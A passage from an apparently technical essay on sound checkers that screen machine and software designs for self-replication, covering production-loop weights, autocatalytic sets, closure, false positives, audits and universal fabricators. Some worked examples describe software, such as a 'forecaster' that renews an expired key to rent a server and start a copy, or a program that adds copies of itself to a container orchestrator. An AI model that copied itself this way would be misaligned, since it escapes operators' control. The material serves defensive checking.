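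3. Chip-making needs a mask, copying a mask needs a mask, and assembly needs a chip, so nothing else can run.

The checker deletes the three processes that can't run. Only part-making remains, so a weight of 1 for robots and 0 for everything else satisfies the conditions, and the checker clears the design. The deletion step is sound because it ignores quantities, and ignoring them can only make more processes seem possible.

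The clearance holds only if there is no mask. If one arrives in a box of second-hand equipment, all three processes can run, and the robots can copy the mask any number of times. A single mask therefore matters far more than a single chip, which would allow only one more robot.

### A process missing from the list

A missing process can make the checker clear a replicator, as happened when the Petri net left out the purchasing software. The same could happen with the robot that can't make chips if every pallet of feedstock came with an electronic tracking tag whose chip fits the robot. If the engineers listed the feedstock but not the tag, the checker could clear the design even though the robots could take a chip from each tag and, because the pallets keep coming, multiply without limit.

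S lacked a column for "open a tag", which adds one chip. With that column included, the weights 1, 1 and 0 fail because opening a tag raises the total by 1.

Omitting a row, by contrast, is safe. If the engineers delete the row for chips, they in effect treat chips as free, which can only make it harder for a design to pass. When they aren't sure whether the site can supply an item, they should delete its row.

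When the site adds a process, the engineers can check whether it breaks a limit by multiplying its column by the old weights. If the result is zero or less, the limit still holds. If it is positive, they need to run the solver again, because different weights might work. A designer could submit the weights with the design as a certificate, and the checker would only have to confirm that they work for the site's own list of processes.

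### Autocatalytic sets

Researchers who study the origin of life have a test for a related kind of closure, in which a group of molecules makes its own catalysts. They call such a group a reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated set, or RAF. "Food" means the molecules that the surroundings supply. As Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, a set of reactions is a RAF if it meets two conditions:

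- Every substance that its reactions consume is either food or something that these reactions can make, starting from food.
- Every reaction has at least one catalyst that is either food or a product of the set. (If a reaction needs two catalysts together, both must be available.)

Checking every possible set would take far too long, since 100 reactions have about 10³⁰ subsets. Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel found a fast method in 2004, which starts with all the reactions and removes those that can't belong to a RAF. Suppose the food is a and b, and there are three reactions:

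1. a + b → c, with catalyst d
2. 2b → d, with catalyst c
3. a + e → f, with catalyst c

The method first finds everything that the reactions can make from food, ignoring catalysts. In this example, they can make c and d, but not e. It then removes any reaction that lacks an ingredient or a catalyst, in this case only reaction 3. It repeats both steps with the remaining reactions. Reactions 1 and 2 have all their ingredients and catalysts, so nothing changes and the method stops. These two reactions are the largest RAF. If no reactions had been left, there would have been no RAF.

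Each round except the last removes at least one reaction, so n reactions take at most n + 1 rounds. In each round, working out the products takes at most about n passes through the list. The calculation therefore needs at most about n³ checks of individual reactions, or a billion for 1,000 reactions. This limit grows polynomially with n, while the number of subsets doubles with each additional reaction.

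Reaction 1 uses d as its catalyst and reaction 2 uses c, but the pair can start with neither present if reaction 1 also happens without its catalyst, as many chemical reactions do, only more slowly. One molecule of c formed in this way is enough to start reaction 2. The definition of a RAF allows for this, while a stricter version requires each catalyst to be present beforehand. A checker should use the stricter version only for processes that are impossible without the catalyst, as chip-making is without a mask, because a reaction that is merely very slow will probably still happen in a tank containing 10²⁴ molecules.

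Finding no RAF isn't enough to show that a chemical design can't replicate itself, because the definition requires every reaction to have a catalyst, and a replicator could use some reactions that run well enough without one. The checker can fix this by giving such reactions a catalyst that counts as food. Conversely, a RAF may not multiply anything of interest. For example, if the catalyst for making a pump seal is among the supplies, the reactions that make the seal form a RAF. The method is better for removing impossible reactions than for deciding whether a design can replicate itself.

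### Loops that make more than they use

Stoichiometric autocatalysis takes quantities into account. ("Stoichiometric" refers to the amounts that a reaction consumes and produces.) Blokhuis, Lacoste and Nghe (2020), in *Universal motifs and the diversity of autocatalytic systems*, derived conditions for it from the standard chemical definition of autocatalysis. In a network without explicit catalysts, a group of substances and reactions is autocatalytic in this sense if:

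- every reaction consumes at least one member of the group and produces at least one
- the reactions can run in proportions that increase every member at once

A cycle of reactions isn't enough for self-replication, because it can regenerate its starting molecules without producing more of them. *Optimization of Kinetic-Stoichiometric Growth Bounds over Autocatalytic Subnetworks* (Blanco and González, 2026) introduces its notation with a network in which two molecules of A make one B, one B makes two Cs, and one C makes one A. Two As therefore return as two As. If A, B and C are given weights of 1, 2 and 1, no reaction changes the total weight. If B could instead combine with food to make three Cs, two As would return as three, and the cycle would be autocatalytic.

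An autocatalytic core is an autocatalytic group that doesn't contain a smaller one. Blokhuis and colleagues found that every core belongs to one of five types. In the original theory, which excludes explicit catalysts, a core has equal numbers of substances and reactions, and each reaction consumes exactly one of those substances.

A search for cores can't replace the test with weights. Suppose a nearby unattended plant makes robots from free feedstock but never makes another plant, and the robots don't make anything. The number of robots grows without limit, so the test with weights flags the design. A checker that looked only for cores would clear it, because the design has no autocatalytic core.

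RAFs and cores come from different theories, but they overlap. According to earlier work that Golnik and colleagues build on, any RAF that needs a catalyst before its own reactions have made it is also stoichiometrically autocatalytic. In random networks of simple polymers, Golnik and colleagues found that a RAF with about 50 reactions could contain up to 5,000 cores, even if it contained no smaller RAF, so breaking one loop in such a network may leave thousands of others intact.

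### Listing every loop

The checker can clear a design by showing that no plan produces extra machines, so it doesn't have to list any loops. A list can help with repairs, though, because it shows which processes occur in many loops and would be good to remove.

Recently built tools list the autocatalytic cores in a cell's metabolic network, the set of reactions it uses to process nutrients. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues presented autogato in *Enumeration of Autocatalytic Subsystems in Large Chemical Reaction Networks* (2025). It draws a network as a graph and assembles possible autocatalytic subsystems from the graph's circuits. Where needed, a linear programming solver then checks whether some combination of a subsystem's reactions increases the amount of every member. Golnik, Vassena and colleagues followed it with autogatito in *Using MR-chordless circuits for efficient enumeration of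 autocatalytic cores* (2026), which skips many circuits that can't contribute to a core.

| Network | Metabolites | Reactions | Tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, core metabolism | 36 | 71 | autogato | All subsystems of the chosen kind in 17.4 seconds, including 33 cores |
| *E. coli* DH5α | 622 | 1,142 | autogato | Subsystems with up to 10 metabolites and 10 reactions in 1 hour 49 minutes |
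| *Helicobacter pylori* | 208 | 333 | autogatito | All cores |
| *Methanosarcina barkeri* | 249 | 402 | autogatito | All cores |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 270 | 456 | autogatito | All cores |
| *Lactococcus lactis* | 264 | 448 | autogatito | Some cores |
| *Plasmodium falciparum* | 297 | 530 | autogatito | Some cores |

Autogato can also list only the cores. With the same size limit, this took about a third of a second for the small *E. coli* network and four minutes for the large one, which had 61,903 cores within that limit. In tests on random graphs, the new circuit search was up to 10,000 times faster than listing every circuit and then discarding the unsuitable ones. Its running time still grew exponentially, so a complete list can be impractical for a somewhat larger or more connected network.

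An incomplete search can't rule out closed production loops in a design. Some cores in the small *E. coli* network have 13 metabolites, so a search that stopped at 10 would miss them. The older program described in *Design principles of autocatalytic cycles constrain enzyme kinetics* (Barenholz, Davidi and colleagues, 2017) wasn't meant to find every autocatalytic cycle and may miss some in any network.

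These programs also delete some very common molecules before they start. Barenholz and colleagues remove all co-factors, the helper molecules that many reactions share, and autogato's tests left out carbon dioxide, water and ADP, among others. This is reasonable for biologists looking for meaningful pathways, but it can hide a loop that passes through a deleted molecule. In the test with weights, deleting the rows for these molecules is safe, because the test still includes every reaction and treats the molecules as being in unlimited supply.

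A robot that makes parts is both an input and an output of the process, but autogato and autogatito assume that nothing is both. The engineers could meet this assumption by splitting the process into two steps, in which a robot and feedstock first become a busy robot, which then becomes a robot and a part.

### Amplification and growth rates

The maximum amplification factor, α\*, measures how strongly a loop can amplify itself. For a given set of process rates, each member of the loop has a ratio of the amount produced to the amount consumed, and the smallest of these ratios is the amplification factor. α\* is the highest amplification factor that any choice of rates can give. Blanco and González cite a theorem that a group is autocatalytic exactly when α\* is greater than 1 and finite, provided that the group also meets the conditions on what its processes consume and produce.

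In the circle of A, B and C, let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the rates of the three reactions. If B makes three Cs, the ratios are f₃/(2f₁) for A, f₁/f₂ for B and 3f₂/f₃ for C. Their product is always 3/2, so the smallest ratio is largest when all three are equal, and α\* is the cube root of 1.5, about 1.14. If B makes only two Cs, the product is 1, so α\* is 1 and nothing grows.

α\* depends on how finely the engineers divide the work into steps. The robot that makes its own chips has an α\* of about 1.11, counting the robot as both an input and an output of every process. If we describe the same plan as a single process that turns one robot into two, α\* is 2. A value of 1.11 therefore isn't safer than 2, even though it is closer to the safe value of 1, and a checker should flag both.

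The factor also doesn't measure growth rate. Blanco and González compare a reaction that turns one A into three at a rate of 0.3 with one that turns one B into two at a rate of 1. A has the higher factor, 3 compared with 2, but grows at a rate of 0.6, while B grows at a rate of 1.

In 2026, Gagrani and colleagues proved an upper bound on how fast a network can grow when all its substances grow in step, under certain assumptions about how reaction rates behave. Each substance's total is the sum of the rate constants of the reactions that consume it, counting a reaction twice if it uses two molecules of the substance. The bound is the largest total multiplied by α\* − 1. Blanco and González's algorithm searches a network for the autocatalytic part with the highest bound.

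They tested the search on artificial networks ranging from 5 substances and 7 reactions to 45 substances and 60 reactions, with five networks of each size. It found the best answer for all of them. The median time for each size ranged from 0.9 to 27.6 seconds, and the slowest run took 187.8 seconds. In the worst case, the search might have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of n reactions, so these times don't guarantee that it will be fast on a network with thousands of reactions.

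The bound can be very loose because the fastest reactions determine it, while the slowest step in the loop limits actual growth. One test used a network of 28 substances and 38 reactions for the formose reaction, which makes sugars from formaldehyde. Across 50 plausible sets of reaction rates, the actual growth rate was typically about 0.3% of the bound and never more than 1.7%.

An overestimate errs on the safe side, and it can be enough to clear a chemical process in a particular reactor. Suppose fresh liquid flows through the reactor and washes out 10% of its contents per hour. If the highest bound for any autocatalytic part of the network is 10% per hour or less, steady growth can't outpace the washout. This clearance applies only inside the reactor, because a spill has no outflow. Blanco and González's method may round the rate constants, and its guarantee then applies to the rounded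 values, so a checker should round them up.

### Closure in factories and printers

Engineers who plan self-replicating factories often describe closure as the percentage of a system's parts or mass that the system can make itself. NASA's 1980 study of a lunar factory cited previous estimates that manufacturing plants in space could reach 90 to 96%, although those plants were meant to make other products rather than copies of themselves. The remaining 4 to 10% would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

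The study also asked more detailed questions, which Freitas and Merkle take up in their book: whether the system can make every kind of part it needs, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. None of these can be answered with a single percentage. The list of processes that could ever run helps with kinds, the test with weights deals with amounts, and growth bounds are a start on speed.

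RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, developed 3D printers that print many of their own parts. The early models could make about half of their parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assembled the printers by hand. The fraction would be different if it were measured by weight or included the nuts and bolts, so closure percentages for two machines are comparable only if both are calculated the same way.

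If a factory makes a share c of its mass, each tonne of product needs only 1 − c tonnes of imports, so one imported tonne supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of product. At 95% closure that is 20 tonnes, so the missing 5% should not be treated as a safety margin against replication.

| Mass closure | Imports per tonne of product | Product per imported tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 kg | 2 tonnes |
| 90% | 100 kg | 10 tonnes |
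| 95% | 50 kg | 20 tonnes |
| 99% | 10 kg | 100 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1 kg | 1,000 tonnes |

The NASA study considered a starting factory of about 100 tonnes. With 95% closure, a stockpile of five tonnes of imported parts would supply one more factory of that size. If engineers improved closure to 99%, the same stockpile would supply five. If a tonne of parts arrived automatically every month, the number of factories would grow without limit. It would increase by one every five months at 95% closure and by one every month at 99%.

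A high percentage doesn't prove that a machine can replicate, either. Suppose each of the robot's four parts weighs a kilogram and its chip weighs a gram. A robot that can't make chips still makes 99.975% of its own mass. With three chips in stock and no way to get more, it can build only three more robots. But a kilogram of chips would be enough for a thousand robots, weighing about four tonnes in total.

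RepRap's printers spread despite their low closure because people could easily buy the missing half and were willing to assemble the printers. In 2011, the project estimated that about 4,500 existed after two and a half years.

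## Combining the tests and handling false positives

The checker clears a design if at least one of the four tests proves that the feature it checks for is absent. It flags a design only if all four features may be present.

| Design | Self-description | Copying machinery | Resources | Production loop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory module, with automatic reordering of controllers | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Flag |
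| Factory module, where a person approves each controller and nothing makes chips | Possible | Possible | Possible | Absent | Clear |
| Pump driver, on a site that controls where program text can go | Absent | Possible | Possible | Possible | Clear |
| Installer that copies only a separately stored, approved pump driver | Possible | Absent | Possible | Possible | Clear |
| Forecaster, where a person approves each server | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible | Clear |

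In the second row, the resource test's result is "possible" because only the production test can rule out controllers made on the site. In the last row, the missing item is a person's approval, which no machine on the site can provide.

The rule is sound if all four tests are sound, because then none of them can clear a replicator.

The tests rule out replication only if the same required feature is absent the whole time. Suppose the module can order parts only by day, when its arms are locked, and can use its arms only at night, when ordering is off. It might still replicate, because it can store the parts it orders by day and assemble them at night.

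### One bad test is enough

Any single test can clear a design, so adding a test can let more replicators through, whereas adding a detector to a security system can catch what the others miss. If three tests are perfect and the fourth misses 2% of replicators, the checker clears 2% of replicators. If all four miss 2% and no two miss the same ones, it clears 8%.

Suppose the site adds a quick search for drawings of the module to its four sound tests. The module with "maintenance routine 7" has no such drawings, so the search returns "absent" and the checker clears a replicator that the other four tests would have flagged. Weak tests are tempting to add because adding a test can never increase the number of false positives.

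### How many harmless designs the checker flags

Suppose, for illustration, that the tests for self-description, copying machinery, resources and production loops flag 30%, 50%, 60% and 10% of harmless designs, respectively. If the results are independent, all four tests flag 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.9% of harmless designs.

The test results probably aren't independent. A compiler can read program files, write new ones and often use a network, so it tends to set off several tests at once, and general-purpose fabricators are an even harder case. In the worst case, every harmless design that the production test flags also sets off the other three, and the checker flags 10% of harmless designs, the same as the production test would alone.

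A site should therefore run all four tests on the same sample of designs and count how many designs trigger all four. The sample has to be much larger than the 13 benign programs on which Kinder and colleagues had no false positives.

If the engineers don't fully trust their tests, they could clear a design only when two tests report an absence. A single wrong "absent" would then not clear a replicator. But if the test results are independent, the share of harmless designs flagged would rise from 0.9% to 12.6%. The tests also share an environment model, so one omission in the model could still clear a replicator. For example, if the model leaves out the purchasing software, the resource test and the production test may both wrongly report an absence.

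Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when replicators are rare. Suppose designers submit a million designs, ten of which are replicators, and the checker flags all ten along with 1% of the rest. The ten replicators are then mixed in with about 10,000 false alarms. If each flag takes two hours to review, reviewing them all takes about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for 11 people. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it would take about 200,000 hours.

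About one flagged design in a thousand is a replicator, so a full-time reviewer would see roughly one replicator a year. A reviewer who approved every flagged design without reading it would be right about 99.9% of the time.

### What software developers tolerate

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes tools that look for bugs in code without running it. It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. Google allows up to 10% of the warnings shown during code review to be effective false positives, but allows none from checks that stop a program from being built. If developers mark too many of an analyser's warnings as "not useful", Google turns it off until its authors improve it.

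Engineers can leave many warnings unfixed when the warnings seem unimportant, as an earlier attempt at Google showed. In 2009, hundreds of its engineers spent a week reviewing warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, but fixed only 16%.

A design checker should report issues while the designer is still working on the design, because timing as well as accuracy affects whether people fix them. Meta, then called Facebook, first ran its analyser Infer overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to developers, who fixed almost none. When Meta instead had Infer post issues as comments during review of new code, developers fixed more than 70% of them, though the rate of false positives was the same.

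Reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent check every bug alarm. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 alarms from the company's advertising software and found that 328 were false. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. At that rate, 10,000 false alarms would take between 1,700 and 3,300 hours, far less than in the example above. But a Tencent reviewer only has to decide whether a particular line of code can fail, while a replication reviewer may have to follow a path through purchasing, networks and machinery.

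Google's 10% limit doesn't carry over to replication checks. It applies to the share of warnings that are unhelpful, not the share of harmless code that gets a warning. If ten designs in a million were replicators, a checker that flagged all ten could raise only one false alarm and still meet the limit. Google's tools are also mostly simple bug finders, which can leave out a warning when a case is unclear, whereas a sound replication checker has to flag every design it can't rule out.

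One part of Google's definition still applies here. A mistaken warning isn't an effective false positive if the developer improves the code in response. Similarly, a flag on a harmless design does some good if the designer responds by removing a network permission the design never needed.

### What DNA companies spend on review

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem closer to the checker's, because missing a dangerous order could be catastrophic. Many compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, then investigate the customer if an order matches. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies flag about 5% of orders and that reviewing one flag can take several hours.

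Most of the cost comes from human review of flags. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) contrasts fairly cheap screening tools with human review, which generally requires highly skilled staff. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many comments on the US screening guidance called manual review of false positives the greatest cost. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of £73 per flagged order to check that the customer is legitimate, compared with £0.53 to screen the sequence.

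False alarms can be much rarer. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, ran an automatic system on more than 150,000 real orders. It would have denied 0.27% of them. Thirty of these denials were false alarms, about one per 5,000 orders, and more than 90% of the denials were for sequences the system was meant to control.

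That result depends on how common controlled sequences are, and they appeared in about one order in 400. With the same false-alarm rate and only ten replicators in a million designs, there would be about 190 false alarms, and only one flag in 20 would be a replicator. A replication checker would also struggle to reach such a low false-alarm rate, because DNA screening can look for matches to a list of known sequences, but no list contains every replicator.

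Rose and colleagues point out that companies that screen voluntarily are at a disadvantage because their competitors can avoid the labour costs of review. A factory that checks its designs could face the same disadvantage.

### Refining the model after a flag

A flag should come with the path by which the model reaches a second working copy. Engineers can then use counterexample-guided refinement, a method that Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for model checking:

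1. The checker finds a path to a copy in its simplified model. This path is the counterexample.
2. It replays the path in a more detailed model.
3. If every step works, the flag stands.
4. If a step fails, the checker adds the detail that the simplified model lacked and runs the whole test again.

Take the forecaster that could read the deployment key through the backup service, and suppose the backup service sees only expired keys.

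| Run | Path in the model | Replay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the key from the backup, rent a server, start a second forecaster | Fails, because the rental service refuses expired keys | Treat "current key" and "expired key" as separate rights |
| 2 | Copy an expired key, exchange it for a current one at the renewal service, rent a server, start a second forecaster | Every step works | The flag stands |

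If the engineers stop the renewal service from accepting expired keys, a third run finds no path and the checker clears the forecaster.

An engineer who just marked the path from run 1 as impossible would have cleared the forecaster too early, because a replication checker has to exclude every path. In bug finding, showing that one path can't happen can be enough to dismiss an alarm. Splitting the key into two rights keeps the model sound because it still covers everything the real system can do.

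Refinement may never finish, since no method can decide every case. Du and colleagues note that the usual methods for ruling out paths work poorly on large programs because the number of paths grows too quickly. A site could limit refinement to 20 rounds, for example, and keep the flag if the case is still undecided.

AI models can speed up this work, but they shouldn't be able to clear a design. The best method in the study by Du and colleagues combined language models with program analysis and removed 94 to 98% of false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. If a similar tool had a 95% chance of keeping each real replicator, and its mistakes were independent, it would have a 40% chance of discarding at least one out of ten. Letting it clear designs would add an unsound fifth test to the combination rule. It could safely rank flags for human review or suggest refinements for the checker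 to verify.

### Running the design

Engineers can also run a flagged design for a limited time, in a simulation or a sealed area where copies can't escape. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that shows what such a run can establish.

BFF is an artificial world of short programs, each 64 bytes long. It joins two programs, runs them as a single program that can rewrite itself, and then separates the halves. The detector tests a program as follows:

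1. It puts the program in the first half of a 128-byte tape, fills the second half with random bytes, and runs the tape.
2. It moves the contents of the second half into the first half, adds new random bytes, and runs the tape again. It repeats this until there have been five runs.
3. It does the same on nine separate tapes.
4. It counts the positions where the final first halves match the original program on at least three tapes. It also counts the positions where the final second halves match each other on at least three tapes. The smaller count is the score.

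Scores range from 0 to 64, and the detector reports a replicator at 48 or more. Knierim and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but their results are similar at any threshold of about 20 or more. They don't require a perfect 64 because a replicator can leave unimportant bytes uncopied.

A program needs working copies over several generations to get a high score, so a high score is good evidence of replication, but it doesn't prove that copying will continue forever. One program scores very highly because it shifts itself by two positions in each run and 56 of its bytes still match, but the shift eventually destroys its copying code. A site should reject such a design anyway, because a small change might remove the flaw.

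A low score can't rule out self-replication. The detector compares bytes in fixed positions, so it misses programs that copy themselves to a different position on the tape. Comparing every possible alignment would help with those, but five runs would still miss a program that starts copying itself on the sixth. A trial run of the factory module can't rule out self-replication either, so its flag should stay.

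The same experiments show why a site can't assume a fixed number of replicators per million designs. When Knierim and colleagues generated programs from uniformly random bytes, about one in 29 million was a replicator. When they kept the same language but made useful instructions more common, the rate rose about 300-fold, to about one in 94,000, or roughly 11 per million.

### Redesigning or limiting the design

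If refinement doesn't clear the design, changing it often takes less work than analyzing it further. The checker can suggest changes by removing one thing at a time, as it did with the forecaster's rights. Google's reviewing system offers fixes in a similar way, and in 2018 developers applied about 3,000 automated fixes a day. The new version has to go through all four tests, because a change that removes one feature may add another.

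Clear explanations also reduce complaints. Sadowski and colleagues describe a correct warning about a text-formatting function. Developers reported the warning as a mistake about once a week until the team rewrote it to say which format the function accepted. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), an engineer's summary of an article about the bug finder Coverity, reports that Coverity avoids highly sophisticated analyses because people can't easily understand the errors these analyses find. A replication checker may need such analyses, so it should at least show the path to a copy in terms the designer knows.

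Some useful designs can't pass the tests even after a redesign. The site can approve them with a numerical cap, such as 50 modules in total, if something outside the design enforces the cap. Building grants can enforce it if only a person can issue them. The engineers add the grants to the environment model and run the tests again. The checker can clear the design if the weights from the production test confirm the cap.

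A promise to count the modules and step in at 50 is much weaker, because it relies on someone noticing in time. The site also has to add up its caps, because approving 200 designs with a cap of 50 each allows as many as 10,000 machines.

A cap limits the number of copies without removing the ability to make them. Knierim and colleagues found something similar when they limited how far BFF programs could build on earlier copying and cancelled any interaction that exceeded the limit. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. A factory module can start multiplying again if someone lifts its cap, so the site needs a new check before changing the limit.

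### How pressure weakens a test

After thousands of false alarms, the people responsible for the checker will want fewer of them. They can make the model more accurate, which takes time and a new proof, or they can ignore whatever causes the most alarms. Both reduce the backlog, so a manager who looks only at the number of flags can't tell which one they chose.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 flags involve the backup service, all 1,000 turn out to be false alarms, and a reviewer proposes that the resource test ignore the backup service. The false alarms don't show that this change is safe, because if one flag in a thousand is a replicator on average, a batch of 1,000 will contain none about 37% of the time. Once the test ignores the backup service, it reports "absent" for the forecaster that can use that service to rent a server, and the other three tests can't prevent the forecaster from being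 cleared.

Other changes have the same effect. A programmer might make a test return "absent" when it runs out of time, or treat an unreadable file as empty. Turning off a noisy test can also be dangerous if the software records the missing result as "absent", because the checker then clears everything. Recording it as "possible" keeps the checker sound, but more designs are flagged.

Reviewers may change a test in a replication checker only if they can show that it still reports the feature in every design that has it. Google says it deploys only analysis tools with low false-positive rates, and it disables analysers that annoy developers. Disabling them is reasonable for bug finders but not for a replication checker.

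### Auditing the checker

An audit can detect a weakened test by submitting known replicators without telling the reviewers. Each replicator should have three features that the checker can't miss and a fourth that is harder to detect. If the checker clears the design, the auditors know which test to examine. They also need a separate control to prevent anyone from building these designs if the checker clears them.

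DNA screening offers a small example. In June 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ordered DNA that included fragments of a controlled virus for use in testing materials. The supplier flagged the order and required further checks on the customer. One order from one supplier is weak evidence of how often screening fails, and Rose and colleagues recommend regular audits. They note that members of the main industry group have their screening audited only when they join.

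The number of planted designs determines how low a miss rate an audit can detect. If a weakened test misses 5% of them, 60 designs give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. If it misses 1%, the auditors need about 300 for the same chance. Planted designs also give reviewers more practice. Adding 100 of them to the 10,000 false alarms and ten real replicators raises the share of flags that reviewers need to catch from about one in a thousand to about one in 92.

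Auditors should also keep every old submission and rerun the checker on all of them after each change to it. Any design that goes from "flag" to "clear" needs an explanation. For the forecaster with the expired keys, the record should contain a proof that no path remains and the new distinction between keys. If it contains only the note "1,000 false alarms, rule removed", the auditors should restore the rule and recheck every design the site has cleared since the change.

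## Fabricators that can build almost anything

A sound checker will flag some useful machines however much it is refined. Suppose the company with the factory module wants a more flexible machine, a fabricator that can build any machine on the site from steel, plastic and stock electronics when someone loads a description. It would replace a dozen special tools, and the owner plans to use it only for pumps, brackets and conveyor parts. A sound checker that examines only the fabricator still has to flag it.

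### Why the flag is unavoidable

Suppose the fabricator, M, can copy its own input files, materials arrive automatically, and anyone can load any file that M can read. After each step is a note on what the step relies on.

1. M builds whatever its input file describes, as long as the object is within its range. (True of any programmable fabricator.)
2. M's own parts are within its range, and so is the work of assembling them and switching them on. (Own parts only. A universal constructor that works with the same kinds of parts it consists of meets this condition automatically, but so does a machine that can build only itself and pump housings.)
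3. M has a finite design, so some input file, φ(M), describes it. (Own parts only.)
4. Given φ(M), M builds a second M, loads it with a copy of φ(M) and starts it. (Own parts, plus the file copier.)
5. The second M does the same, and so does each later one, so the number grows without limit. (Own parts, plus the automatic deliveries.)
6. Anyone can load φ(M), so a check that covers every input has to cover that one, and a sound checker can't clear M. (No new assumption.)
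7. Banning φ(M) doesn't help, because M can also build a slightly different fabricator, or a machine that builds M, and each of these has its own file. (Universality, or at least a range much wider than M's own parts.)

The first six steps also apply to the machine that can build only itself and pump housings, so it needs a flag too. But it has just two useful input files, and removing one of them makes it harmless. Step 7 makes a universal constructor much harder to approve.

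Suppose two sites buy identical fabricators. The first site loads φ(M), while the second makes only pump parts for 20 years. A checker that reads only the machine's design has to give the same answer for both sites, and soundness requires that answer to be a flag. The flag is a false positive at the second site, and a better analysis of M can't remove it because the sites differ only in what they load into M. The checker also needs information about which inputs M will accept.

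Salespeople may call a machine universal when it can make only one kind of product. A printer that can make any plastic shape can't make itself if its motors contain copper and steel, so step 2 fails unless the site supplies motors.

### Being able to compute anything

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler and colleagues, October 2025) shows that the ability to carry out any computation is not a reason to flag a design. Almost every machine with a microchip has this ability, within the limits of its memory, so a checker that flagged it would have to flag most pumps with electronic controls.

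The paper distinguishes two kinds of universality. A cellular automaton is locally universal if it can run any computation inside a bounded region, which may grow as the computation needs more memory. It is globally universal if its whole infinite grid can imitate any other automaton of the same or lower dimension, with neighbouring regions of the grid standing for the other automaton's neighbouring cells.

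Cotler and colleagues proved that an automaton whose heads halt on entering each other's territory has no replicators. This automaton is locally universal but not globally universal. A head can work out its own description, but it can't create another head or recruit an existing one. Similarly, an office computer that prints its own circuit diagrams doesn't produce another computer unless something in the building acts on the diagrams.

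The theorem concerns the rules of the automaton, which correspond to a site's surroundings, not to one machine. Those rules prevent any head from multiplying. In von Neumann's grid, the same computation could control an arm that builds things. A general-purpose chip alone therefore doesn't justify a flag, but the theorem doesn't clear every design that has one. The checker has to find out what the chip's outputs can move, write or start.

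Global universality implies that replicators exist. Cotler and colleagues adapt von Neumann's machine to one dimension, so every dimension has an automaton that contains a replicator, and a globally universal automaton can simulate it. This only shows that some patterns in the automaton replicate, so an engineer at a site with equally flexible rules should check each design rather than flag them all.

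Reversible automata, which can run backwards as well as forwards, fall between the two kinds because they can contain universal self-replicators but can't imitate irreversible automata. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell responds only to itself and its two neighbours, can carry out any computation. The researchers conjecture that it also supports universal self-replication, but nobody has proved this.

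The definition of local universality also limits how much computing the translation between cells and computation may do. Without that limit, the translation could do all the computing while the automaton did almost nothing. The checker should likewise treat a 3D printer and its slicer as one machine, because the printer only follows simple movements. The slicer is the program that cuts a 3D model into layers and works out the movements for each.

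### What real fabricators can make of themselves

| Fabricator | What it can make of itself | What the surroundings have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop 3D printer | Plastic brackets, gears and housings | Motors, electronics, metal rods, assembly |
| Machine shop | Most metal parts of its lathes and mills | Motors, bearings, control electronics, machinists |
| Fab lab | Frames, circuit boards and simple machine tools | Chips, motors, laser tubes, people |
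| Modular assembler robots | Complete assemblers | Ready-made modules |
| Compiler | A complete compiler | Its source code, something that runs the result |
| Package installer | A complete installed copy | Its own package, another computer |
| Container orchestrator | Another orchestrator | Computers, permission to use them |

The physical fabricators all fail step 2 when they work alone. A machine shop comes fairly close to passing. David Gingery's books for home workshops, which began in 1980, explain how to cast the parts of a metal lathe from scrap aluminium and then use the unfinished lathe to help make the rest of itself. The builder still needs a motor and a lot of time. A fab lab, a small workshop with laser cutters, milling machines, 3D printers and an electronics bench, can also make circuit boards, but not the chips that go on them.

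The modular robots can't make modules, but they can still multiply if the site supplies modules automatically, without a person having to release each one.

Step 2 usually holds in software. Engineers who build the GCC compiler from source normally have it compile itself, have the new version do the same, and compare the two results. The Python installer pip can install itself. Kubernetes, a widely used container orchestrator, keeps a list of the programs that should be running and starts any that are missing. A program with permission to edit that list can add a copy of itself with the same permission, and each copy can do the same.

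None of these tools normally spreads, because people decide when to run a build or grant a permission. A checker should therefore examine where the output can run and who can start it. Checking whether a compiler could produce another compiler adds little. For physical fabricators, it is usually more useful to examine the parts they cannot make.

### Ways to approve a fabricator

A site that uses a fabricator able to build a wide range of things has to control something outside the machine's design. There are five main ways to do this.

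| Method | Guarantee | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each machine-and-input pair | No approved job creates a replicator | A check and a possible delay for every job | Harmless jobs add up to a fabricator |
| Restrict the accepted inputs | Only approved products can appear | Unusual work has to wait | Someone changes the list or bypasses it |
| Withhold an essential part | The parts handed over limit the number of new fabricators | A person has to guard and count the parts | The machine makes, salvages or replaces the part |
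| Broadcast the instructions | Building stops when the signal stops | A permanent link and a central computer | Something stores the signal or sends it automatically |
| Cap the output | The total stays below the cap | Harmless work stops at the cap too | Each copy gets a new cap |

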